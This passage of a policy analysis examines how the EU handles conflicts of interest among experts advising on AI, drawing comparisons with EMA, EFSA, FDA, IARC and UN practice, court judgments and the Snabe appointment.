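In June 2026, the European Commission invited specialists to a workshop on external evaluators of AI models through its *Call for participants* (2026). It selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating models and the quality of their thinking on AI governance, and experts from 19 of them attended the online meeting on 15 July. The Commission published the results on 21 October in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, along with a report on the workshop.

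The AI Office proposes to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. A qualified evaluator has evaluation skills and knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology or computer security, while an independent one is free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the idea but raised concerns, and they suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its position as provisional.

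A score can distinguish between ties that a ban treats alike. If one evaluator earns 3 per cent of its income from OpenAI and another earns 70 per cent, a yes-or-no rule must admit or exclude both, because both have a contract with a provider. A financial score could rank the first well above the second. A managerial score could take account of a provider's executive on the evaluator's board, and an operational score could reflect whether the provider chooses the tests or can cut off access halfway through. Evaluators would also have a reason to improve their scores, for instance by finding other sources of income.

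If the AI Office simply added up the scores, an evaluator's brilliant biologists could offset its financial dependence on the company whose model it tested. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this. Assessing independence from one provider at a time could also miss dependence on the industry as a whole. An evaluator that got a third of its income from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might seem independent enough of any one of them, but it would rely on AI companies for all its income and so have reason to avoid upsetting them.

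The AI Office may well go on to score the organisations that attended the workshop. They know the work best, but they also have an interest in criteria that suit them. The panel could soon face the same difficulty. On 23 November its members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, and if that work comes to include the scoring system, members from METR and Apollo could end up advising on how to grade their own employers.

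The proposal applies to organisations that evaluate models, and the AI Office has not suggested using it for the panel. Membership is a yes-or-no decision, so a score would still need a cut-off. A score would be more useful for assigning tasks. If a member's employer scored low for independence from Anthropic, that would be a reason to keep the member off work about Anthropic, but the member could still be a good choice for a task about Google.

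A score of this kind would not settle most of the dispute about grants. It measures independence from the provider, so a safety group funded entirely by Coefficient could receive full marks for financial independence. If the OpenAI Foundation funded the group and the model came from OpenAI, the AI Office would first have to decide whether an organisation that controls a provider counts as part of that provider.

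## How company experts advise the Commission by other routes

Someone who works for an AI provider cannot join the scientific panel but can still advise the Commission in other ways. The AI Act provides some of these, including a seat on the Advisory Forum or an appearance at a panel hearing. Others, such as a post as special adviser to a commissioner, are older than the Act and have their own rules on conflicts of interest.

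### The Advisory Forum

The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the AI Act as a whole. The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. They serve two-year terms, renewable once. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do three European standards organisations.

The Act requires the panel's members to be independent. For the Forum, it instead requires the Commission to balance commercial against non-commercial interests, and small firms against larger ones, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains. The same criteria apply to the two co-chairs, whom the members elected on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and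 Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer of the Portuguese company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

Starkdata supplies an AI-powered analytics platform, so it is almost certainly a provider. The ban would therefore keep Santos Nunes off the panel, but her job at a company qualifies her to speak for companies on the Forum.

The Forum writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. The Commission must also consult the Forum, among others, when requesting technical standards. The Forum cannot send qualified alerts. At the November meeting, the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and asked them to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, subjects on which the Office may want advice.

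ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) asks whether the Forum will become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". ECNL, a non-profit that works on civil society's legal rights and has a member on the Forum, counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total. Universities and public bodies can also be non-commercial, so this count doesn't prove that the Forum is unbalanced.

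ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, so the Forum did not exist while the EU was working on guidelines for high-risk AI and on the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. Companies with lobbyists in Brussels could still make their case in ordinary meetings, so the delay probably hurt smaller organisations most. In April 2026, civil society groups complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the AI Office had not told them enough about the selection.

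### Hearings before the panel

Under the European Commission's regulation, the panel may invite stakeholders, including companies, to give evidence at thematic hearings while it prepares advice or an alert. The chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing if at least three members want one. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions, but it does not have to open the hearing to the public.

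The regulation does not define "stakeholders" or require them to declare their interests. The lack of a declaration matters more for a professor who appears as a neutral witness but has a grant from Google than for a Google engineer, whose employer everyone knows. The panel could ask witnesses who funds them and put that question into its rules of procedure.

Hearings let members question company staff directly, which makes up for some of the knowledge the ban keeps out. But a company is unlikely to discuss its secrets or its worst incidents when the Commission will publish the conclusions. A hearing about a possible alert would also warn the provider about it. For confidential details, the panel would still need the AI Office to send a request for information.

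### The workshops for model providers

The chairs met providers of general-purpose models in separate workshops while drafting the code. There was a practical case for this, because providers knew best what a commitment would cost and whether their systems could meet it, but they also had the most to gain from a weaker text.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critical report on the drafting of the AI Code of Practice. It describes civil society's role as "Potemkin participation" and mentions a private meeting between Google and the Commission in January 2025. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes the report's claims that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI. dig.watch's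 *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the report accuses of having privileged access.

The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. This denial is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, unless other groups had comparable meetings with the chairs.

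It is harder to tell whether the access changed the code. Technology companies did not get everything they wanted, since they complained that the drafts were too restrictive. Publishers and other rights holders also objected, saying that the drafts conflicted with copyright law. The published drafts show which commitments became weaker, but not whether the chairs gave in to pressure or learned in a workshop that a commitment would not work.

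### The rules for special advisers

Special advisers assist commissioners for about 25 days a year on average, according to the European Commission (2026). Some come from universities. Anu Bradford, a law professor, advises Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, on digital regulation and the geopolitics of AI. Under the EU's staff rules, special advisers are expected to have other jobs, which may be in the field they advise on.

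In 2017 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, described how the Commission checks prospective advisers. Candidates list their outside activities and sign a declaration that they have no conflict of interest. The commissioner who wants the adviser, or that commissioner's head of cabinet, then signs a "statement of assurance", either confirming that there is no conflict or accepting a "potential risk for the Commission's good name" and setting out measures to limit it. The Commission's personnel department reviews the documents, and the commissioners jointly appoint the adviser.

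In the Ombudsman's view, special advisers should not advise on matters in which their outside employers have an interest. But working in the same general field is not automatically a conflict. The Commission distinguishes a "theoretical" link from a "specific" one. In its example, a board member of a food company could advise on simplifying tax rules in general, but advising on the VAT rate for food companies would raise the issue of a conflict.

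The Ombudsman accepted this distinction but found it hard to apply when an adviser's mandate was vague. She also found that the Commission could not explain how it assessed advisers who sat on or chaired the supervisory board of a company in their policy area. She suggested that the Commission draw up a table of examples. Applicants to the scientific panel currently have no similar worked examples.

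### The appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe

On 3 June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens' supervisory board, as special envoy for industrial AI. He is an unpaid special adviser to Virkkunen and to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen until 31 March 2027. In *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission says it chose him for expertise that is "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". His mandate covers data centres, computer chips, cloud services and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and he will write a report with recommendations.

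Snabe agreed to suspend his seats on Google Cloud's advisory board and the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. He kept his position at Siemens. Haeck (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules weeks earlier.

A week after the appointment, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, Transparency International EU and The Good Lobby asked the Commission to revoke it. In their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), they wrote that Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on EU lobbying and pointed out that Snabe still owned C3.ai shares worth over $4 million. He was on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba. The four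 groups argued that even the strictest safeguards could not make him impartial.

Snabe's tie to Temasek is less troubling than the others because Temasek invests so widely that few pieces of advice would affect it much. His tie to Bloom Energy is a more direct problem because data centres are a particular focus of his mandate. Suspending his board seat at C3.ai leaves him with shares whose value still depends on the company's success. The panel's declaration form would require him to list those shares, which are worth several hundred times its €10,000 threshold.

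Forty-one members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its full assessment of the conflicts. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission did not regard his Siemens role as a conflict. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission stood behind the AI Act and that Snabe was "there for the other side", meaning innovation.

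A second spokesperson, Balazs Ujvari, promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but did not describe them, citing data protection (Cuomo, 2026, *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special envoy ...*). The Commission also told journalists that Snabe would work only on innovation and have no part in legislation or regulation. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) adds that safeguards will also apply after he leaves the post.

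The Commission reasonably argues that special advisers make no decisions and that someone who has run large industrial companies knows what stops them from using AI. But its distinction between innovation and regulation doesn't match its own announcement, in which it asks Snabe to help ensure coherence between innovation and "the EU's legislative framework". Advice that a rule is holding back factories concerns both regulation and innovation.

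The Commission has used a similar defence before. The European Ombudsman recorded that when critics questioned the outside work of Pat Cox, a special adviser on consumer policy, the Commission replied that he advised on communicating the policy, not on defining it.

Data protection is a weak reason for keeping the safeguards secret, because the Commission could ask Snabe for permission to release his documents. In 2017 the Ombudsman found that the Commission usually released advisers' lists of activities and statements of assurance on request, and that it did not seem to have trouble getting the advisers' permission.

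By September the Commission had still not answered the four groups' letter, and on 10 September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, presents it as an inquiry into the appointment. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as an inquiry into the missing reply. The European Ombudsman's case page of 12 November, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), covers the substance of the matter. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman has reached a conclusion.

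Snabe has continued to work in the meantime. On 18 November he told the AI Board about his approach and the coming blueprint for an industrial AI strategy, according to Uuk. The leaders of the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum spoke at the same meeting.

### The consultancies hired for the code

The AI Office paid outside organisations to support the drafting of the code. It gave the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, which belongs to the Accenture group, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the two consultancies had a direct commercial interest in the rules.

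Kroet reports that the two groups cited Wavestone's 2023 announcement that it would work with Microsoft to bring the AI assistant Copilot into French companies, and the "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award it received in 2024, the year the drafting began. They also cited Accenture's substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender ruled out organisations with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance", and the groups argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a vested interest.

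The tender's wording is a little more lenient than that, because the test is whether the interest could affect the work. A consultancy that only organised meetings had less chance to favour Microsoft than one that sorted comments or suggested wording. It is also hard to say which kind of rules would benefit Wavestone. It might sell more Copilot projects under light rules, but consultancies also earn money by helping clients comply with complicated ones.

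In 2020 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for giving the asset manager BlackRock a contract to study how banking supervision should take account of environmental and social factors. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" about BlackRock's interests, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. The Commission strengthened its internal guidance on what it calls "professional conflicting interests" in August 2022, as the Ombudsman noted in a later case, so the stricter guidance was in place when the AI Office hired help for the code.

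Before they complained, the two groups said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission's denial about access to the drafting did not address the contracts, and it is unclear whether it ever publicly answered the charge about them. The outcome of the complaint is also unclear. The Commission published the code about five weeks after the groups complained to the Ombudsman, so a finding against the Commission would almost certainly have come too late to affect the text.

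### Disclosure, exclusion and closeness to decisions

The table compares these routes with the scientific panel.

| Route | What must be disclosed | Who can be excluded | How close to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Interests, on a published form | Anyone with a job or relevant contract at a provider; others case by case | Advises the AI Office on particular models and can send alerts |
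| Advisory Forum | Membership, in a public register | Applicants without recognised expertise or who would upset the balance | Gives general advice on request |
| Panel hearing | Participants and conclusions | No stated rule | Informs the panel, which advises the AI Office |
| Provider workshops | Minutes, promised to participants in the drafting | No independence test for company staff | Direct contact with the chairs who wrote the code |
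| Special adviser | CV and a declaration of no conflict; no routine publication of the list of outside activities | Anyone whose conflict the Commission considers unmanageable | Direct access to a commissioner |
| Consultancy | Conflicting interests, to the Commission during the tender | Bidders whose interests could harm the work | Supports the officials and chairs during drafting |

The rules are not stricter for advisers who are closer to power. A panel member who helps with a reporting template must publish five years of research funding, while Snabe can speak directly to the Commission's president and the public does not know which subjects he must avoid. The difference is partly justified, because panel members may see a company's confidential documents and help to start proceedings against it. But an adviser on industrial strategy can influence rules and public spending that affect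 hundreds of companies.

### Whether separation solves the problem

The argument for separating interested advice from independent judgement is that listeners can allow for an interest they know about. When Santos Nunes speaks at the Forum, listeners know she represents companies, and Lázaro Cabrera can answer her. If a panel member said the same thing, it would carry the authority of independent science. Companies can still warn the AI Office that a rule is unworkable without voting on alerts about their competitors or reading those competitors' files.

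Critics can reply that much of company experts' influence is hard to see. Technical standards are an example, because a company that follows the official standards for the AI Act can presume that it complies with the requirements they cover. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a complaint that the bodies writing these standards do not have to disclose who works on them and do not publish minutes of their meetings. Outsiders who do not know who writes the standards cannot take those people's interests into account. The inquiry led to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

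Special advisers and private meetings with lobbyists existed long before the panel, and the provider workshops ended before it had any members. Snabe would probably never have applied for a seat. These examples therefore don't show that the panel's ban pushed company influence into other channels. A more defensible criticism is that the Commission applies its most detailed rules only to the panel, and the panel's reputation for independence may reassure people about decisions that other advisers influenced.

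ICCL suggested moving experts with conflicts of interest to the Forum. This would keep only part of their value, because company representatives on the Forum would not see the confidential answers from providers that an insider could read for a panel task.

The Commission could answer much of the criticism about special advisers without excluding anyone. The Ombudsman suggested in 2017 that the Commission routinely publish their lists of outside activities and the statements of assurance. Readers could then check whether Snabe has to stay out of discussions about power for data centres while he sits on Bloom Energy's board.

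## What courts and other expert bodies show about excluding experts with conflicts

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the Commission on whether to approve new medicines, adopted its first rules on experts' interests in 2004. Drug companies have since challenged its choice of experts in court. The judgments matter for AI because they rest on the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds every EU institution. The Commission must meet the same minimum standard when it fines an AI provider or classifies a model, even if the scientific panel's own rules are less strict.

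### An expert who worked on a possible rival

In 2018 the French company D&A Pharma applied for permission to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee on human medicines advised against approval. When the company asked for a re-examination, the committee consulted a group of outside experts and again advised against approval. The Commission refused permission in July 2020.

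The company objected to two of the outside experts. One was the principal investigator (the scientist who leads or coordinates a company-sponsored trial) for the European trial of AD 04, another treatment for alcohol dependence, developed by Adial Pharmaceuticals. The other advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on particular medicines. EMA's rules at the time allowed both experts to take part, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, saw no problem with this, partly because the company had not shown any sign of bias in what they did.

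In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed with the lower court. It held that an EU body must offer enough guarantees "to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias. A company does not have to prove that an expert was actually biased, which it could hardly do because the experts deliberate in confidence. The judges also rejected the argument that a group's joint opinion cancels out one member's interest, since any member can sway a discussion, not only the chair. For the same reason, excluding an expert who is running a trial of a rival product from the final vote is not enough if that expert can still join the discussion.

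The European Medicines Agency (EMA) defended its rules as a balance between impartiality and expertise. The Court of Justice accepted that the need for good advice can justify relaxing the standard somewhat. But it said EMA may not apply restrictions that are too weak "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

The Court annulled the Commission's refusal, but for a different reason. EMA's guidelines promised that a company could have the standing expert group in the relevant field consulted, and EMA had set up a special group instead of using the one on psychiatry. The judges did not decide whether AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals. They found only that the General Court had been too quick to rule this out on the ground that one was for people who want to drink less and the other for people who want to stop. The Court's press release, *Marketing authorisations for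 medicinal products* (2024), goes further than the judgment and presents the expert's conflict of interest as established. The judgment is strong authority for the standard, but not an example of a court annulling a decision because of an expert's ties.

### University hospitals that make medicines

An earlier case, Germany and Estonia v Pharma Mar, concerned experts whose employer had a small commercial side. In 2018, the Commission refused to authorise Aplidin, the Spanish company Pharma Mar's medicine for a bone marrow cancer. Two of the experts EMA had consulted were employed in connection with a university hospital. The hospital controlled a cell therapy centre that counted as a pharmaceutical company under EMA's rules. The General Court therefore treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company and annulled the refusal.

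The two governments appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for them in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023*. Estonia had told the judges that four of the 4,656 employees at its only university hospital, in Tartu, made medicines. At the Charité in Berlin, at most 100 of 20,900 did. The Court concluded that excluding everyone at such hospitals could create a shortage of experts, especially on rare diseases, because university and hospital staff form the largest part of EMA's network. People who work for the medicine-making unit, or collaborate with it, must still be excluded.

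The Court sent the case back to the General Court, but before a new ruling the Commission withdrew its refusal, which was almost six years old, and asked EMA to reassess the medicine. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024 revoking Decision C(2018) 4831 (final)* (2024), the European Commission noted that one of the experts had been involved in developing a rival product. EMA's rules had allowed this, but after the D&A Pharma judgment the Commission no longer trusted those rules to guarantee impartiality. The General Court then closed the case and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, according to European Biotechnology's *EC ordered to pay cost of PharmaMar vs EMA case*.

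EMA again recommended refusal. EMA's *Aplidin* explains that patients in the main study had lived only about a month longer without their disease getting worse. The company withdrew its application in July 2025. The expert's tie therefore probably didn't change the scientific conclusion, but it helped keep the matter open for seven years.

The D&A Pharma judgment also affected medicines still under review. Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports that EMA discarded its neurology group's advice on Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug. The group had met on 11 March 2024, three days before the ruling. Applying the conflict rules delayed the drug's approval process.

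### What this means for a fine or a risk classification

The closest parallel to the medicines cases would arise if the Commission designated a model as having systemic risk after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, because the panel's advice would have started the procedure and might have shaped the result. The Court of Justice stressed that the outside experts' opinion had a "potentially decisive influence" on the final decision. If a panel member with a serious conflict had helped to write the alert, the provider could ask the court to annul the designation, as ICCL warned in a 2024 letter citing the judgment. The Commission could start again with other experts, but the provider's heavier duties under the designation would lapse in the meantime.

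A fine would often be easier to defend. If a panel member had only suggested a question and the provider's own documents proved the infringement, the member's influence on the decision would be remote. The Commission would be in a weaker position if its main evidence was an evaluation of the model by a panel member with a tie to a competitor. If the fine were annulled, the Commission would have to repay it and would need new evidence unaffected by the conflict.

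The judgment also casts doubt on excluding members only from cases about companies they have ties to. The expert in D&A Pharma had no tie to the company whose medicine was under review, but a refusal could benefit the sponsor of a competing product. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, and most of them compete with one another. A member who holds a large stake in OpenAI could profit from a decision against Anthropic, and so may have to stay out of both companies' cases. Excluding a member only from a former employer's cases is easier to defend when the job ended two years ago, because the D&A Pharma ruling was about current interests.

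One restriction in the panel's rules is asking a conflicted member to abstain from voting, but this would be risky if the member still joined the discussion.

Pharma Mar is more reassuring for the Commission. Under its reasoning, a provider would struggle to overturn a decision just because a panel member's university also runs a chatbot. But the Court was interpreting EMA's rules, which expressly exempted research organisations, and the AI panel's regulation does not. The Commission would have to argue by analogy and rely on the regulation's qualifier about contracts and jobs that could affect independence.

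### How EMA rewrote its rules

EMA tightened its policy after the two judgments. The new version, *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), has applied since May 2025. It sets a fixed consequence for most kinds of tie, whereas the AI panel's rules do so only for current jobs and contracts.

| Tie to a company | Ordinary EMA expert | AI panel member |
|---|---|---|
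| Current job | Barred | Barred |
| Job that ended in the past three years | Kept off that company's medicines | Declare; officials decide |
| Shares held directly | Barred, whatever their value | Declare above €10,000; officials decide |
| Diversified, independently managed fund | Need not be declared | Unclear |
| Company grant to the expert's institution for the expert's work | No restriction, but cannot be rapporteur on that company's medicines | Declare; officials decide |
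| Spouse's job | Kept off that company's medicines | Declare; officials decide |
| Plan to take a job at a company | Must report it at once; excluded from all work | Must probably report a job once accepted |

Most EMA experts who have worked for a drug company are excluded only from work that concerns that company. The rule is stricter for chairs of EMA's scientific committees, who may not have worked for any drug company in the past three years. When Uuk proposed waiting periods for AI evaluators, he described this stricter rule as if it applied to all EMA experts.

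The entry on grants is the most useful for AI. EMA lets a professor with company funding advise and vote, but another expert must lead the work on that company's products. The AI Office could adopt the same rule without losing any members. EMA also treats an organisation that controls a drug company as a drug company. A similar clause for AI would settle whether a personal contract with the OpenAI Foundation counts as a contract with a provider.

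EMA loses little expertise by banning directly held shares, because experts can sell them. Its waiting period would be harder to apply to AI experts. Doctors learn about new medicines by treating patients and running trials in hospitals, so a medicines expert can stay up to date without working for a drug company. Much of the equivalent knowledge about AI models exists only inside the companies that train them.

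### How many experts EMA lost

Only four members of EMA's committees or other groups had a company interest that the new rules made incompatible with membership, according to the agency's annual report on independence, *2025* (2026). All four gave up the interest and stayed. The number of registered experts rose from 4,755 at the end of 2024 to 5,276 a year later, and 934 new experts registered during 2025.

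These figures are evidence against the claim that strict rules leave expert bodies short of experts, but they do not quite refute it. They leave out anyone who never applied because of the rules. They also do not measure quality, and a specialist in a rare disease may be much harder to replace than one would expect from the total.

In the previous year's report, EMA's *2024* (2025), 3,813 of the 4,755 experts, or 80 per cent, had declared no interests. Another 403 had indirect interests, such as a company grant to their institution, and 539 had direct ones, such as a recent job at a company. The number with indirect interests rose to 971 in 2025, mainly because experts now have to declare that they work for a university or hospital. EMA found that this rarely led to restrictions. With more than 5,000 experts, EMA can usually find a substitute for somebody with a conflict. That would be harder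 for the AI panel, which has 60 members, of whom perhaps two or three know a given subject well.

People outside EMA disagreed about the likely effect of the new rules. The BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents medical societies, feared that the rules would "unduly affect availability of highly qualified experts". EFA, a European patients' organisation, worried about the effect on patient representatives, who are few and have often advised companies on what patients need. The medical journal Prescrire objected to the idea that EMA must trade impartiality for good advice, and called it a "myth" that competing interests prove expertise. According to EMA's *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published*, the agency received 35 comments in its consultation and made no major changes.

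Prescrire is right that a company contract is poor evidence of skill. But companies want the best investigators for their trials, so some of the people with the most relevant experience will have ties to them.

EMA also checks the forms more thoroughly than the AI panel's rules require. In 2025 it compared every new expert's declaration with their CV and found errors in 46 of 934, or about 5 per cent. Fifteen of the 46 experts had left out recent work for a company. The same error rate on the AI panel would mean about three faulty forms. A later check of 225 members found 23 problems, mostly inconsistent or poorly kept records, and EMA reports that no expert with a competing interest took part as a result. The previous year's check found three members who had joined discussions they should have stayed out of.

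The minutes of EMA's scientific committees list the restrictions EMA applies to experts, so a reader can see that an expert stayed out of a discussion. The AI panel's published declarations do not show this.

### The food safety authority and its critics

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on pesticides, additives and other risks in food. Its scientific units assess each expert's declaration and its lawyers confirm the result, with spot checks twice a year. A paper for EFSA's board in December 2023 called the system "robust". EFSA's *Trusted science* explains that if EFSA punishes an expert for hiding a conflict, it also reviews the scientific work that person contributed to. The AI panel's rules provide for dismissal but do not require such a review, which would help the Commission find out which of its decisions were at risk.

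Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that nearly 60 per cent of the experts on EFSA's panels in 2013, and 46 per cent in 2017, had commercial ties that EFSA had allowed. Food Safety Magazine reports the group's allegation that most of the panels' chairs and vice-chairs had commercial interests. These counts differ from EFSA's own assessment mainly because the two used different definitions. EFSA asked whether an interest fell within the narrow subject of the expert's panel, while the group counted ties to any company that EFSA's work might affect.

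The same dispute could easily arise over AI. A grant from Google for research on translation has little to do with biological weapons, so an official who looks only at the task would probably let a professor with that grant work on tests for weapons knowledge. A critic would answer that Google still has to pass those tests. General-purpose models make the narrow approach harder to defend for AI than for food, because one company's model can fall under almost every task the panel has.

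EFSA tightened its rules in 2017 by introducing a two-year waiting period for several kinds of interest and capping industry funding at 25 per cent of an expert's research budget. A percentage limit suits AI laboratories quite well because it distinguishes a professor with one small company grant from a colleague whose whole group depends on company funding.

There are signs that conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of experts, but there is no firm measure of how much. Whitworth (2025), in *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey*, reports that respondents named the "narrowing pool of unbiased experts" among EFSA's most important challenges and blamed conflict-of-interest policies. These responses reflect perceptions and do not show how many good applicants EFSA turned away.

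### Whether ties change votes

The best evidence on whether ties affect advice comes from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. The FDA can let a member with a conflict vote if it needs that person's expertise, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. About 28 per cent of the members and voting consultants had disclosed a conflict, and only 1 per cent of members had stepped aside. When the researchers recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts, support for the drug fell at most meetings, but the majority position stayed the same at all of them.

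Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) used a longer record in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, covering nearly 1,400 voting members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company that made the drug had odds of voting in its favour about 1.5 times as high as members without ties. The odds were about five times as high for members who sat on that company's advisory board and had no ties to its competitors. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting for the company, the chance would be about 60 per cent for the first group and 83 per cent for the second.

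Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such tendency. This is some evidence that experts who take money from across an industry are not lenient toward all of it, though voting on one drug differs from advising on rules that would cost every company money.

Neither study proves that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may invite people onto their advisory boards because those people already like their products, and that opinion may also explain their votes. The FDA had also kept out some experts with the most serious conflicts, so the effect of those ties is unknown. Lurie's recount removed only the conflicted members' own votes. If those members also persuaded colleagues during the meeting, which is the kind of influence that worried the judges in D&A Pharma, the recount underestimates their effect.

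For the AI panel, the findings support treating a seat on a company's advisory board more strictly than a small grant. They also suggest that one biased vote among 60 will rarely decide whether the panel issues an alert. They are less informative about rapporteurs, who draft advice that may never go to a vote. Nobody can repeat these studies on AI experts yet, because the panel has existed for only six months and does not publish how its members vote.

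### Experts who share knowledge but do not judge

Some bodies let experts with conflicts of interest share their knowledge but exclude them from drawing the conclusions. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) does this when it judges whether a substance causes cancer. Its working groups consist of experts without disqualifying interests. IARC can add a few "invited specialists", who have critical knowledge but also a conflict of interest. They may join the discussions, but they do not draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, and they take no part in the final classification.

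EMA has a stricter version, called the "expert witness", which it can use when only a few people have the necessary expertise and all of them have competing interests. The witness gives written or oral evidence and may attend the meeting only while the company is present. The company can ask questions too, and the witness leaves before the experts deliberate.

EMA's version is the safer model for the Commission. IARC's specialists stay for the discussions, which under the D&A Pharma judgment could be enough to raise a legitimate doubt about a decision. The AI panel can already invite company staff to its thematic hearings, so it could introduce expert witnesses through its rules of procedure without changing the AI Act. The rules would need to require witnesses to leave before the members discuss their evidence.

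This arrangement would probably work less well for AI than for cancer. IARC bases its classifications mainly on published studies, so an industry toxicologist helps the group interpret data that everyone can read. An engineer from Anthropic would be most useful for unpublished information, such as how often a model misbehaved in training, which the company may forbid the engineer to discuss. Witnesses could still explain which records a large laboratory is likely to keep, which would help members write better requests for information.

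### The UN scientific panel on AI

The United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in 2026 that set off a dispute about the panel's independence. The dispute included press reports of members' ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism in Tech Policy Press. They pointed out that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. It had named its funders, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The researchers added that none of this was evidence of capture.

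They also questioned the panel's priorities. Its report gave more space to catastrophic risks from advanced AI than to the harms of systems already in use, which matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. The researchers did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its topics, so that readers could tell whether the priorities were carefully considered or just reflected who was appointed. A declaration of interests would not settle this, because an expert can have strong views about which risks matter without a financial stake in them.

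Another of their criticisms is that the UN report relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. This problem applies to any panel that judges AI companies. The EU's panel could have 60 members with no ties to providers and still face it, since much of what the panel knows about unreleased models comes from the companies' answers to the AI Office. Medicines experts also depend on company trials, but outside doctors run many of those trials in hospitals, and EMA can require a company to submit the results before it sells the medicine.

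The Commission has already published the declarations of the EU panel's members, which puts the panel ahead on disclosure. The researchers compared disclosure practices elsewhere and found that they vary widely. EMA puts individual forms in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the UN's climate panel has a committee review the forms in confidence. The researchers recommended the more open practices, plus a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal.

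The researchers' proposal for the secretariat fits the EU at least as well as the UN. An office with its own policy mandate runs the UN panel's secretariat, and the researchers want that office clearly separated from the scientific work. The AI Office has a similar double role, since it helps to manage the conflicts of interest of experts whose advice it then uses. A company challenging a decision in court would have reason to ask how the AI Office had handled those conflicts, and the Office could answer better if somebody outside it had reviewed the difficult cases.

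## Whether the rules leave enough qualified experts

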